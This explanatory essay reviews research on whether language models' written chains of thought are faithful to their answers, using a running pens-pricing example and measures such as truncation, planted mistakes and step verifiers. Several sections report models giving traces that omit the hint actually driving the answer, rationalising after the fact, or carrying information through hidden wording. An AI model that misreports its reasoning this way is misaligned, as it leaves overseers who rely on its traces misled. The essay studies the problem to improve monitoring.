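# Do step-by-step verified reasoning traces make a language model's chain of thought more faithful to its answer?

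## What it means for an answer to come from the stated steps

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text a language model writes between a question and its final answer. It may include calculations, restatements of the problem, guesses and corrections, and in recent models it can run to many pages. Models that write a trace solve more hard problems than models that answer immediately. The answer might not follow from the written steps, and even when it does, the model may not have used them to reach it. This matters because people who check AI systems for errors or bad intentions have come to rely on the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer.

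One proposed remedy is to fine-tune models on verified traces, in which an external verifier has accepted every step. The verifier might be a calculator, a proof checker or a tool that returns real results. Most traces are instead unconstrained rationales, free prose that nothing outside the model has checked. A calculator can establish that the steps are correct, but showing that the answer comes from those steps requires separate evidence.

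### One model writes both

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and one token is drawn. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models for self-consistency, puts the process in two expressions. Write *p* for the prompt, *c* for the trace, *a* for the answer and θ for the model's parameters:

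$$c \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid p), \qquad a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid p, c)$$

The trace *c* depends on the prompt *p*, and the answer depends on both. Because the model still has the prompt as input when it writes its answer, the answer need not vary with the trace. A model that gave the same answer probabilities for every possible trace would satisfy both expressions. A shortcut is a route from the question to the answer that bypasses the written steps.

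A model can take shortcuts more easily on some problems than on others. One pass through a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, performs a fixed amount of sequential computation. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that a single pass therefore cannot carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. Written steps avoid this limit because each token becomes input to the next pass. In an idealised setting that they take from Merrill and Sabharwal, a transformer with *t(n)* written steps on an input of length *n* can simulate any Turing-machine computation of *t(n)* steps. A sum with two operations does not need written steps, so the model has least use for a trace on easy problems, where traces look tidiest. The range of problems that models can solve without a trace is also growing. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency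 Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra can complete a much larger set of tasks with no trace.

A model may need to write a trace to reach its answer, yet not use the reasoning stated in it. Davies and Bearman describe models that use the extra forward passes that writing provides, while the words do not reflect the computation. They also describe hidden encoding, where the choice of wording carries information that an ordinary reader would miss. The more familiar failure is rationalisation after the fact, in which the model settles the answer before it writes the reasons.

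Training influences which of these habits a model acquires. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example texts token by token. In reinforcement learning, an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward is given for individual steps. In their plain forms, all three methods evaluate only what the model wrote, not the computation inside the network that produced it.

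### Twelve pens

Suppose a model is asked what 12 pens cost at a shop that sells them at £3 each and takes £6 off the bill. A good trace has two lines, "12 × 3 = 36" and "36 − 6 = 30", and the answer is 30.

Suppose a model writes "12 × 3 = 38", then "38 − 6 = 30", and answers 30. The answer is correct only because the errors in the two steps cancel, which would be a strange coincidence if the model had really worked forward from 38. A grader who checks only the final answer would give it full credit.

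Or let the model write both lines correctly and then answer 33. Every step would pass a calculator, and the answer contradicts them.

The cases are harder when both lines of the trace are correct and the model answers 30. To find out whether the model used the first line, an experimenter can cut the trace after it, change "36" to "46", and let the model continue. (*Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, uses this method, replacing one step with a contradictory one and having the agent regenerate everything after it.) One model still answers 30, so its answer did not come from the number in the altered line. Another model writes "46 − 6 = 40" and answers 40.

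Only this last result is evidence that the original answer was path-faithful. An answer is path-faithful when it follows from the stated steps and the model relied on them to reach it. Before the edit, the model that would stay at 30 and the model that would move to 40 had written identical text, so reading it or checking its arithmetic could not have distinguished them.

The path-faithful model got the pens question wrong, which for some purposes is a defect. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the traces of 13 models and found that small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy, while larger ones lost far less. They count the loss as fragility, but it is also a sign that the small models were using the steps. The larger models' results are harder to interpret, because a model that still answers 30 may have ignored the altered line,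 or it may have corrected the mistake and redone the sum. If it writes "that should be 36" and continues from there, the new trace supports the answer.

A further reason to treat a move to 40 as evidence and not as proof is that the model may change its answer because it rereads the altered text, even if it would not otherwise have used that step. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) reports a stricter version of the pens test, using chains of two to six lookups among made-up words in which each altered step implied a known new answer. Editing the text of a step moved the small open model Qwen3-4B to the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Leaving the text alone and replacing the model's internal activations where it had stated the step, using activations from a run in which the step came out differently, did so 76.9% of the time. The gap suggests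 that rereading explains some of the moves. It may overstate this a little, since replacing the activations of the original fact in the prompt, which the paper treats as the method's ceiling, moved only 83% of answers. For Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, the rate from replacing activations at a stated step fell from 68.4% on two-step chains to 29.7% on six-step chains.

### Four properties, one word

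Researchers use "faithfulness" for at least four properties of a trace, and the pens separate them.

| Property | Definition | In the pens example |
|---|---|---|
| Step validity | Each step is correct given the question and the steps before it | A calculator accepts "12 × 3 = 36" |
| Grounding | The supplied evidence supports the step | The shop's price list gives £3 a pen |
| Sufficiency | A reader given only the steps could work out the answer | Someone who sees the two lines, but not the question, says 30 |
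| Causal dependence | Changing the steps changes the answer the model gives | "46" goes in and 40 comes out |

A trace can have the first three properties and lack the fourth. The model that still answers 30 after the edit had written valid, well-grounded steps from which anyone could get the answer. Conversely, a model that misreads the price as £4, writes "12 × 4 = 48" and "48 − 6 = 42", and answers 42 because of those lines has relied on its steps but is wrong. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and valid when its steps are correct and consistent with one another. Many papers don't separate the two as clearly, so a reader has to look at the experiment to learn which property it measured.

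Causal dependence can be looser or stricter. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that randomly shuffling the lines of a finished trace lowered reasoning models' accuracy by less than half a percentage point, whereas shuffling the individual tokens brought it close to zero. The models therefore needed the content of the lines but hardly needed their order. In the pens trace, a model might simply find "= 30" and copy it, in which case its answer would depend on the text but hardly follow the argument.

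Some definitions fit none of the four rows. *Position* defines a trace as faithful if the model's behaviour on altered prompts matches what its reasoning implied. Many experiments instead test whether the trace mentions the influence of a planted hint. Most of the best-known figures come from these experiments.

### How often steps and answer come apart

In the standard demonstration of this problem, Turpin and colleagues (2023) put biasing features into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their traces gave other reasons. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this work and its best-known successor, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues. Chen's team inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of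 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Surprisingly, the traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it.

Young repeated the design on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model family and training method predicted it better than size did. These percentages depend partly on how the traces are classified. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young classified the same 10,276 traces in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was the user's own opinion, agreement between classifiers was sometimes barely better than chance.

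Zaman and Srivastava raise a more basic objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026). They argue that a trace that omits a hint is incomplete, which is different from being disconnected from the answer. An earlier version of the paper (2025) adds that a transformer computes many things in parallel, so any step-by-step account must leave something out. By tracing causal pathways, they also found that a hint the model never mentions can still change the answer through the trace. Suppose a model is told that a professor thinks the answer is 33, and it wrongly writes "12 × 3 = 39" and then "39 − 6 = 33". The trace doesn't mention the professor, but the answer may well depend on the steps, which the hint has changed. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, likewise argues that traces that omit a cue are often not pure rationalisation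 after the fact.

This seems right, so although the hint experiments are good evidence that traces leave out causes of the answer, they are much weaker evidence that the answer did not come from the written steps.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin and colleagues showed in 2025 that models asked separately whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X sometimes answer yes to both and argue for each answer, though at most one of the arguments can be sound. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a reasoning model that picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list. Its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason, but the model chose the show in 30 of 30 runs when it was first in the list and in 4 of 30 when it was last.

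Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, went at the steps directly and across many commercial models. They deleted one sentence of the trace at a time and recorded how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like the pens, the rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.8% for GPT-5.4, against 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini and over 90% for two DeepSeek-R1 models. They call the low scorers' reasoning decorative. (They also report a "sufficiency" score, but it records whether a single sentence on its own yields the answer, so a high value counts against the model.)

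Calling a step "decorative" because deleting it leaves the answer unchanged claims more than the test can support. If "12 × 3 = 36" is deleted from the pens trace, the next line still reads "36 − 6 = 30", so a model that relied entirely on the written steps would still have the number it needs. Long traces repeat themselves far more than that. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), traces on one mathematics dataset averaged between about 96 and 191 steps, depending on the model. Basu and Chakraborty's own results show most clearly that a model can need its trace while rarely depending on any single sentence. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of the GSM8K problems right without a trace and 96% with one, yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

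Little has been published about the successors to those models. According to Davies and Bearman, who reviewed developers' disclosures up to October 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model's traces are less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios. Anthropic's automated audits keep finding unfaithful reasoning in Claude models, though less of it in the more powerful ones. Google DeepMind does not report faithfulness tests systematically in its safety reports. None of the three publishes results from a set of tests that covers rationalisation, unused text and hidden encoding together, so no single faithfulness rate can be given for current frontier models.

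There is also some evidence for faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do on related inputs. For Qwen 3 32B, predictors were right 71.2% of the time without the explanation and 81.4% with it, which removes a bit more than a third of their errors. An explanation unconnected to the model's behaviour should not help. But most of the errors remain, and predicting a model's behaviour well does not show that the model worked through the stated steps.

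### Right answers, wrong reasons

Verification is most obviously useful when the steps themselves are wrong. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) collected 10,734 traces from three small, older open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The questions covered school mathematics (GSM8K), school science (ARC) and combining facts from several documents (HotpotQA). The models worked under four conditions: an ordinary prompt, a prompt with relevant passages supplied, a request to criticise their own reasoning, and a request to verify each step as they went. Three other language models then graded each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Advani called a trace flawed if its average score fell below 0.8.

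Among right answers, the share with a flawed trace was 50.2% for Mistral, 55.2% for Llama and 69.3% for Qwen. By task, the share ranged from 51.4% on the science questions to 67.9% on HotpotQA. One of Advani's examples resembles the pens example, where the errors cancel. A model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies by 0.2 but writes the product as 12 instead of 16, and so gives the right answer.

The threshold is strict, since a single half-mark in a two-line trace lowers the average to 0.75 and the trace counts as flawed. The graders were also language models, and their agreement was substantial but imperfect. So "more than half" is best read as the share of traces with any flaw, many of which were not nonsense. The study also measured only step validity. A right answer after a wrong step suggests that the model got the answer some other way, because working forward from the error would usually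 have produced a wrong answer. But the wrong step might have been irrelevant, or a later step might have corrected it, and Advani did not edit steps to check.

Supplying passages raised the average step scores, most of all on HotpotQA. Among the flawed steps that Advani sorted by type, the share with calculation errors fell from 60.3% to 52.7%, while the share with invented facts rose from 25.2% to 29.7%. Ordinary search results would probably help less, since these passages were chosen to contain the correct information. The higher scores don't show whether the answers drew on the steps.

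### The hypothesis

The hypothesis behind training on verified traces is that if a model learns to write correct steps, its answers should come to follow from them. There is a decent argument for this. An unchecked collection contains some traces whose last line disagrees with the answer and others that reach the right number through faulty arithmetic. A model that imitates them learns that written steps are a poor guide to what comes next. Once those traces are removed, the last line always agrees with the answer, so training should strengthen the model's habit of taking its answer from that line. Nwadike and colleagues want validity checked mechanically wherever possible, by redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying tool calls. Such checks would catch the pens trace with "38" in it. Comparing the last line with the answer as well would catch the 33.

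In a verified collection, the question predicts the answer too, which weakens the hypothesis. "12 pens at £3 with £6 off" always appears with the answer 30, just as "36 − 6 = 30" does. A model that can do the sum in one pass can match the training text equally well by going straight from the question to the answer or by using the steps, and the text favours neither. This shortcut may not exist for problems too long for a single pass, so the hypothesis is more plausible for them.

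An experiment can test the claim that training on verified traces makes a model's chain of thought more faithful. After that training, changing "36" to "46" should move the answer to 40 more often than it did before, and more often than after the same amount of training on unchecked traces. A rise in the number of correct steps or correct answers would not be enough to support the claim.

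## How to measure whether an answer depends on its steps

The result of changing "36" to "46" is easy to interpret because the altered line implies a definite new answer. A long solution to a competition problem may not contain a number that can be swapped with such a clear effect, and editing ten thousand traces by hand is impractical. Researchers have therefore built measures that a program can run on any trace. Some change the text and record what happens to the answer, while others examine the model's probabilities or internal activations without changing the text.

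### Cutting the trace and planting mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran two tests that many later measures build on. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

In the truncation test, researchers cut each trace before the first sentence and again after every sentence, and asked the model for an answer each time. They counted how often that answer matched the one the model gave after the full trace. The score is the area above the curve that plots the share of matches against the fraction of the trace kept. A model whose answer never changes has a flat curve at 100% and scores 0. Scores ran from 0.02 on the easier ARC science questions to 0.44 on AQuA, a set of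 algebra word problems.

In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one AQuA question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the other model changed "24%" to "20%", the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Scores on this test ranged from 0.07 to 0.52, and they ranked the eight tasks in almost the same order as the truncation scores did.

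Neither score tracked how much the trace improved accuracy, so a model can depend on steps that barely help it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet LogiQA had the second-highest score on both tests.

Lanham's team also replaced traces with strings of dots to test whether the extra computation alone was useful, and accuracy did not improve. When they had a model paraphrase the original traces to test whether the wording carried hidden information, accuracy barely fell. These results are decent evidence about a 2023 model writing four sentences, but weak evidence about current models, which write for pages.

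Truncation and planted mistakes measure different things, because a model can follow steps that it does not need. Imagine four models that all write the correct pens trace and answer 30:

| Model | Answer with no trace | Answer after "46" goes in | Truncation test | Mistake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can do the sum at once and ignores the text | 30 | 30 | No dependence | No dependence |
| Can do the sum at once but follows the text | 30 | 40 | No dependence | Dependence |
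| Needs the steps and follows them | Something else | 40 | Dependence | Dependence |
| Needs the steps and repairs errors | Something else | 30 | Dependence | No dependence |

A model that depends on its steps but corrects a wrong one before answering is arguably path-faithful, yet the mistake test gives it the same score as a model that ignores the trace.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left no room for a written repair. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and read the answer immediately. They worked with logits, the raw scores a model gives to candidate tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let *LD* be the margin between the right answer's logit and the best wrong answer's. (They also divide each margin by a constant for the model, but the constant cancels.) Their score is the percentage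 of the margin that the corruption removes:

$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both scored above 96. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, Llama scored 84.3 and DeepSeek 20.6. Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 on PrOntoQA but still got 99% of the puzzles right. Its negative score means that corrupting the trace made Gemma more confident of the correct answer, which is evidence against the trace having produced that answer.

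This design also has weaknesses. The model can still correct the error silently in the pass that produces the answer. Because the later steps are deleted, a fall in confidence may come from the missing text as well as from the false step. On GSM8K the largest fall came at step 5 of 6, where there was little left to delete, so the false step probably caused most of that fall. When an answer had several tokens, Ye and colleagues scored only the first, and 30 and 33 can start with the same token, depending on how a model splits up numbers.

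### How late the answer settles

Truncation becomes more sensitive if we record the probability of the answer at each cut and not just whether the answer changed. This is the idea behind Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), one of two scores from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, who found that outcome rewards alone do not reliably raise either of them. Take a trace of *T* tokens. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the probability that the model gives its final answer if it has to answer after the first *k* tokens, and *p<sub>T</sub>* the probability after the whole trace. Then

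$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Bernoulli(*p*) is a yes-or-no variable that comes out "yes" with probability *p*. Here "yes" means this answer and "no" means any other. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two yes-or-no variables it equals

$$\mathrm{JS} = h\!\left(\tfrac{p_k+p_T}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(p_k)+h(p_T)\big], \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

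where *h* is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, and at most 1 bit.

Suppose we cut the pens trace at four points, the last at its end, and the model gives 30 probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. At each of the first three cuts, the average of 0.1 and the final 0.9 is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.1 and 0.9 each have an entropy of 0.469 bits. Each of those cuts therefore contributes 0.531 bits, and the last contributes nothing. The mean is 3 × 0.531 ÷ 4, or about 0.40 bits. A model that gives 30 a probability of 0.9 at every cut scores 0.

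A score of 0 shows that the model did not need the steps it wrote. Yu and colleagues go a little too far in reading it as showing that the answer depends on the question alone, since the model in the second row of the table above would score 0 and still follow a planted "46".

High and low scores can both mislead. If the model finishes the sum halfway through and spends the rest of the trace checking it, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. CIR then drops to 0.27, although the answer came from the steps just as much as before. Conversely, the probability may jump only because "30" has just appeared in the trace and the model can copy it. Some of the model's early uncertainty may also come from the unusual position of having to answer in the middle of a sentence.

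### Whether a reader could get the answer from the steps

Yu and colleagues' other score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests the trace with a second model instead of the original one. They first delete the final answer wherever it appears in the trace. The second model, GPT-4o mini in the main experiments, then reads the remaining text twice, once with the question and once without it. They instruct it to follow the steps exactly, use no outside knowledge and reply that it found no answer if it cannot finish. The trace scores 1 if the two replies agree and 0 if they differ.

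With "30" removed, the pens trace reads "12 × 3 = 36" and "36 − 6 =". The second model can finish the subtraction with or without the question, so the trace scores 1. Suppose the trace instead contained only an instruction to multiply the price by the number of pens and subtract the discount. It would score 0, because the second model would get 30 with the question but would have no numbers to multiply without it.

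The score is lenient because it compares only final answers. A trace containing only "36 − 6 =" would pass, although it never shows where 36 came from. The score also compares the second model's two replies with each other, not with the original model's answer. The trace containing "12 × 3 = 38" would probably pass because it would lead the second model to answer 32 both times, even though the original model answered 30. A trace that only repeats the question could also pass, since it contains everything the second model needs to solve the problem itself. To address this, Yu and colleagues made a stricter version, SR−, which also removes paraphrases of the question.

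For these reasons a low SR is more informative than a high one. If a capable reader cannot recover the answer from the steps, something is missing from them. If the reader can, the original model may still have answered without using the steps, which would give an SR of 1 and a CIR of 0. A model can also have a low SR and a high CIR if it relies heavily on steps that nobody else could follow.

### Three conditions on the flow of information

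Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put both ideas into one framework, which they then used to design training methods. In a faithful trace, they argue, information from the prompt *P* reaches the answer *A* by way of the chain of thought *C* and not by a shortcut. They set three conditions:

$$\text{sufficiency: } H(A\mid C)\ \text{is low}$$
$$\text{completeness: } I(P;A\mid C)\approx 0$$
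$$\text{necessity: } A \text{ depends causally on } C$$

*H*(*A* | *C*) is the uncertainty about the answer that is left after we read the trace. *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*), a conditional mutual information, is how much we could still learn about the answer from the prompt after reading the trace. The hint experiments mostly test completeness. If a professor's suggestion of 33 changes the answer and the trace doesn't reflect it, the prompt holds information about the answer that the trace lacks. Necessity is another name for causal dependence. A trace can meet any one of the three conditions and fail the other two.

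To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the trace to a separate reference model *q* and compute the entropy *H<sub>q</sub>*(*A* | *C*) of its answer. If *q* gives 30 and 33 a probability of one half each, the entropy is 1 bit.

For the other two conditions they use attention masks. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, and a mask stops it from drawing on chosen ones. Blocking the answer tokens' view of the prompt gives the distribution *p*(*A* | *C*), and blocking their view of the trace gives *p*(*A* | *P*). They compare each with the unmasked distribution:

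$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid C)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid P)\big)$$

*D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*x*/*y*) over answers drawn from the first distribution, where *x* and *y* are the probabilities that the first and second distributions give to an answer. "DE" stands for direct effect. Suppose the prompt contains the professor's hint, and the model gives 33 a probability of 0.9 and 30 a probability of 0.1. When the prompt is masked, the correct trace leads the model to give 33 a probability of 0.1 and 30 a probability of 0.9. KL-DE is then about 2.5 bits, which is a clear sign of a shortcut. A faithful trace should have a low KL-DE and a high KL-Nec.

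The mask blocks less information than the formula implies. It stops the answer from attending directly to the prompt, but the trace tokens have already attended to it, and their activations can carry information about the prompt that their words do not contain. A model could carry the professor's hint to the answer this way, and KL-DE would not detect it.

Gradients are a third tool. A gradient here is the rate at which the model's loss on its own answer changes as we nudge the internal vector for one token. Add up the sizes of these gradients separately over the tokens of the prompt, the trace and the answer, and call the three totals *G<sub>P</sub>*, *G<sub>C</sub>* and *G<sub>A</sub>*. Then

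$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P+G_C+G_A}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P+G_C+G_A}$$

These are the prompt's share and the trace's share of the answer's total sensitivity. They describe the effect of tiny changes, and replacing "36" with "46" is a larger change. The sums over tokens also don't adjust for the number of tokens, so a long trace may get a large share partly because it is long.

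Jia and colleagues checked the measures on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with hints added. They kept the cases where the hint changed the answer and had four language models judge whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also gave Qwen's traces higher faithfulness scores. KL-Nec showed a clear difference between the two models but incorrectly scored DeepSeek's traces as more faithful.

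I would not read much into either result. The check involves only one pair of models, and a random measure would rank two models correctly half the time. The check's standard, whether a model acknowledges a hint, is also closer to completeness than to necessity. KL-Nec may even have measured necessity correctly. The hint is in the prompt, so a model can still follow it after the trace is removed, and its answer will barely change whether or not the trace acknowledged the hint.

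KL-DE has a separate problem when a model is nearly certain of its answer, as trained models often are. If masking the prompt cuts the answer's probability from almost 1 to one in a thousand, the divergence is about 10 bits. A cut to one in a million gives about 20 bits, though in both cases the model would practically never give that answer without the prompt. On a model trained to repair code, Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE rose and fell with the entropy of the answer, while Grad-DE changed more smoothly. They treat the gradient measures as their main evidence but describe them as diagnostics, not a definitive causal test.

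### Looking at single steps

Most of these scores summarise whole traces. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to find the step at which a model settles on its answer. They used the logit lens, which feeds activations from an intermediate layer directly into the model's output stage, to see which token the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. At the end of each step, they used this to measure the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if it exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the answer had appeared in the text yet.

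Across nine open models and seven sets of problems, the two indicators agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the roughly 168,000 mismatches, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", which Li and colleagues describe as text that a model keeps writing after its answer is settled.

The definition does not fully support that description. A step counts as confabulated if the two indicators disagree and the answer's probability moves by less than 0.02. This can also happen when the correct answer has appeared in the text but the model has not yet committed to it. According to the appendix, about 85% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the model had not committed two or more steps ahead of the text, so some of that 58% may not reflect early commitment.

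Their interventions are more convincing. Replacing the text of steps that fell only into this group changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing neighbouring or random steps did more damage. Whatever those steps were for, the answer did not depend on what they said. A reader would struggle to pick them out, too. Three language models that labelled the traces mostly from the text agreed well with one another, but their majority verdict matched the label from the activations only 24% of the time. (Part of that gap arises because they labelled whole traces and the activation method labelled steps.)

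Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, added the question of which steps ought to matter. A language model reads the trace and works out, for each step *A<sub>i</sub>*, the smallest set of earlier steps *σ<sub>i</sub>* that would justify it. The dependence of that step on everything before it then splits in two:

$$I(A_i;A_{<i}\mid q) = \underbrace{I(A_i;\sigma_i\mid q)}_{\text{on steps that justify it}} + \underbrace{I(A_i;A_{<i}\setminus\sigma_i\mid q,\sigma_i)}_{\text{on other steps}}$$

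Unfaithfulness is the second part's share of the total, summed over the trace and the answer. Inefficiency is the share of all dependence that belongs to steps that don't lead to the answer. If the pens trace included a detour to calculate the price of 100 pens, the detour's dependence on earlier lines would count as inefficiency, even if the arithmetic was correct.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues gave a model its own earlier answer, told it that an expert agreed, and instructed it not to mention this. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on a set of competition problems, but unfaithfulness over the whole trace did not rise. Telling the model to avoid redundant reasoning cut inefficiency from 35.6% to 17.7%. Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was correct, which is another reason not to use accuracy as a proxy for faithfulness.

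The method relies on a strong language model to map which steps support which. Because every term is conditioned on the question, the method can compare the influence of earlier steps with one another, but not with the influence of a shortcut from the question.

### Repairs, easy questions and conflicting tests

Training on verified traces makes the problem of repairs worse. A model that has seen thousands of correct steps may become better at recognizing "46" as an error. Fewer of its answers would then change to 40, and a simple count would show lower faithfulness even if the model relied on its steps as much as before. Evaluators can avoid this by reading what the model writes after the planted mistake. If it explicitly corrects the mistake, its answer still follows from the text, whereas "46 − 6 = 30" suggests that the number came from somewhere else. Lanham's team regenerated the rest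 of the trace, so either continuation could appear, but their score counts only whether the final answer changed.

Easy questions distort the results in a similar way. Lanham and colleagues gave models of different sizes sums with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers to add. Models gave the same answer with and without a trace more often when they were larger or had fewer numbers to add. On seven of their eight ordinary tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. Larger models can solve more of these problems without writing anything down, so this doesn't necessarily mean they are less honest about their reasoning. For the same reason, any training that improves a model will lower its truncation scores. A fair comparison would use only problems that the model fails without a trace both before and after training.

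In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) tracked a safety-related signal inside Qwen 3-4B as it judged whether requests for music playlists were harmful. They planted flawed reasoning halfway through the model's traces. Where planted errors tended to change the verdict, the signal shifted and stayed shifted for several steps. In easy cases, the shift was small and soon faded. They caution that sensitivity to planted errors does not prove that a model relies on its trace alone.

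The tests can go wrong in many ways, so they often conflict. The clearest example is ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles that Li, Yang and their co-authors used. Models solved almost none of the puzzles without a trace and over 94% with one, so by a truncation test the trace was necessary. Yet the timing of the models' internal commitment matched the text on only about a third of steps or fewer. Both findings can be true, because a model may need only the first few lines of its trace. Across all the tasks in the study, the timing score was almost unrelated to a separate measure of how early models committed (a correlation of 0.05).

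Agreement between tests can also mislead. Truncation and planted mistakes ranked Lanham's tasks almost identically, but both give low scores when a model can answer without its steps, so the shared ranking may partly reflect how difficult the tasks are. Agreement is stronger evidence when the tests would fail for different reasons. For verified traces, a sensible pair is planted mistakes, with repairs counted separately, and truncation on problems the model cannot solve without writing out steps.

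## How a reasoning step is checked from outside the model

A verifier needs only the text the model wrote, not experiments on the model such as planting mistakes or cutting traces, so it can run on every trace in a training set. Verifiers range from calculators to other language models, and differ in what they can check and how often they are wrong.

### What goes in and what comes out

Before a verifier can judge steps, someone has to decide where each step ends. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on a new line. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, split traces with fixed rules, averaging 8.4 steps per solution on MATH, a set of competition problems.

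How a trace is divided into steps can change whether a checker accepts it. If each line of the pens trace is a step, two of the steps are false equations, "12 × 3 = 38" and "38 − 6 = 30". But a checker may well accept the whole trace as a single step, because its conclusion, "the pens cost £30", is true.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, a theoretical paper on verifiers that learn from examples, give a formal definition. Write *x* for the question and *τ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *τ<sub>ℓ</sub>* for the steps so far. A verifier is a function

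$$h(x,\tau_1,\ldots,\tau_\ell)\in\{\text{YES},\text{NO}\}$$

that returns YES if the last step, *τ<sub>ℓ</sub>*, is a valid inference from the question and the earlier steps, assuming that those earlier steps are correct. It runs on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. It accepts the trace if every output is YES, and otherwise reports the position of the first NO.

This only works if the question and the earlier steps contain everything needed to judge the next one. Balcan and colleagues make this local-checking assumption precise by supposing that the class *H* of possible verifiers contains a perfect one, *h*\*. Whenever the earlier steps are correct, it agrees with an oracle *O*, such as a human expert:

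$$h^*(x,\tau_{1:\ell}) = O(x,\tau_{1:\ell})$$

The assumption is safe for the pens but less safe for a step that depends on a fact the model recalled without writing it down.

After the first error, the definition allows any verdict. If a model writes "12 × 3 = 38" and then "38 − 6 = 32", the verifier may accept or reject the second line, which is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. A strict verifier also rejects traces in which the model corrects its own mistake. If a model writes "12 × 3 = 38" and then "no, that should be 36", the first line gets a NO and the whole trace fails. Fully verified traces are therefore tidier than what reasoning models normally write. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of training data, *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, that this kind of cleaning can remove the failures and retries that show which of an agent's actions mattered.

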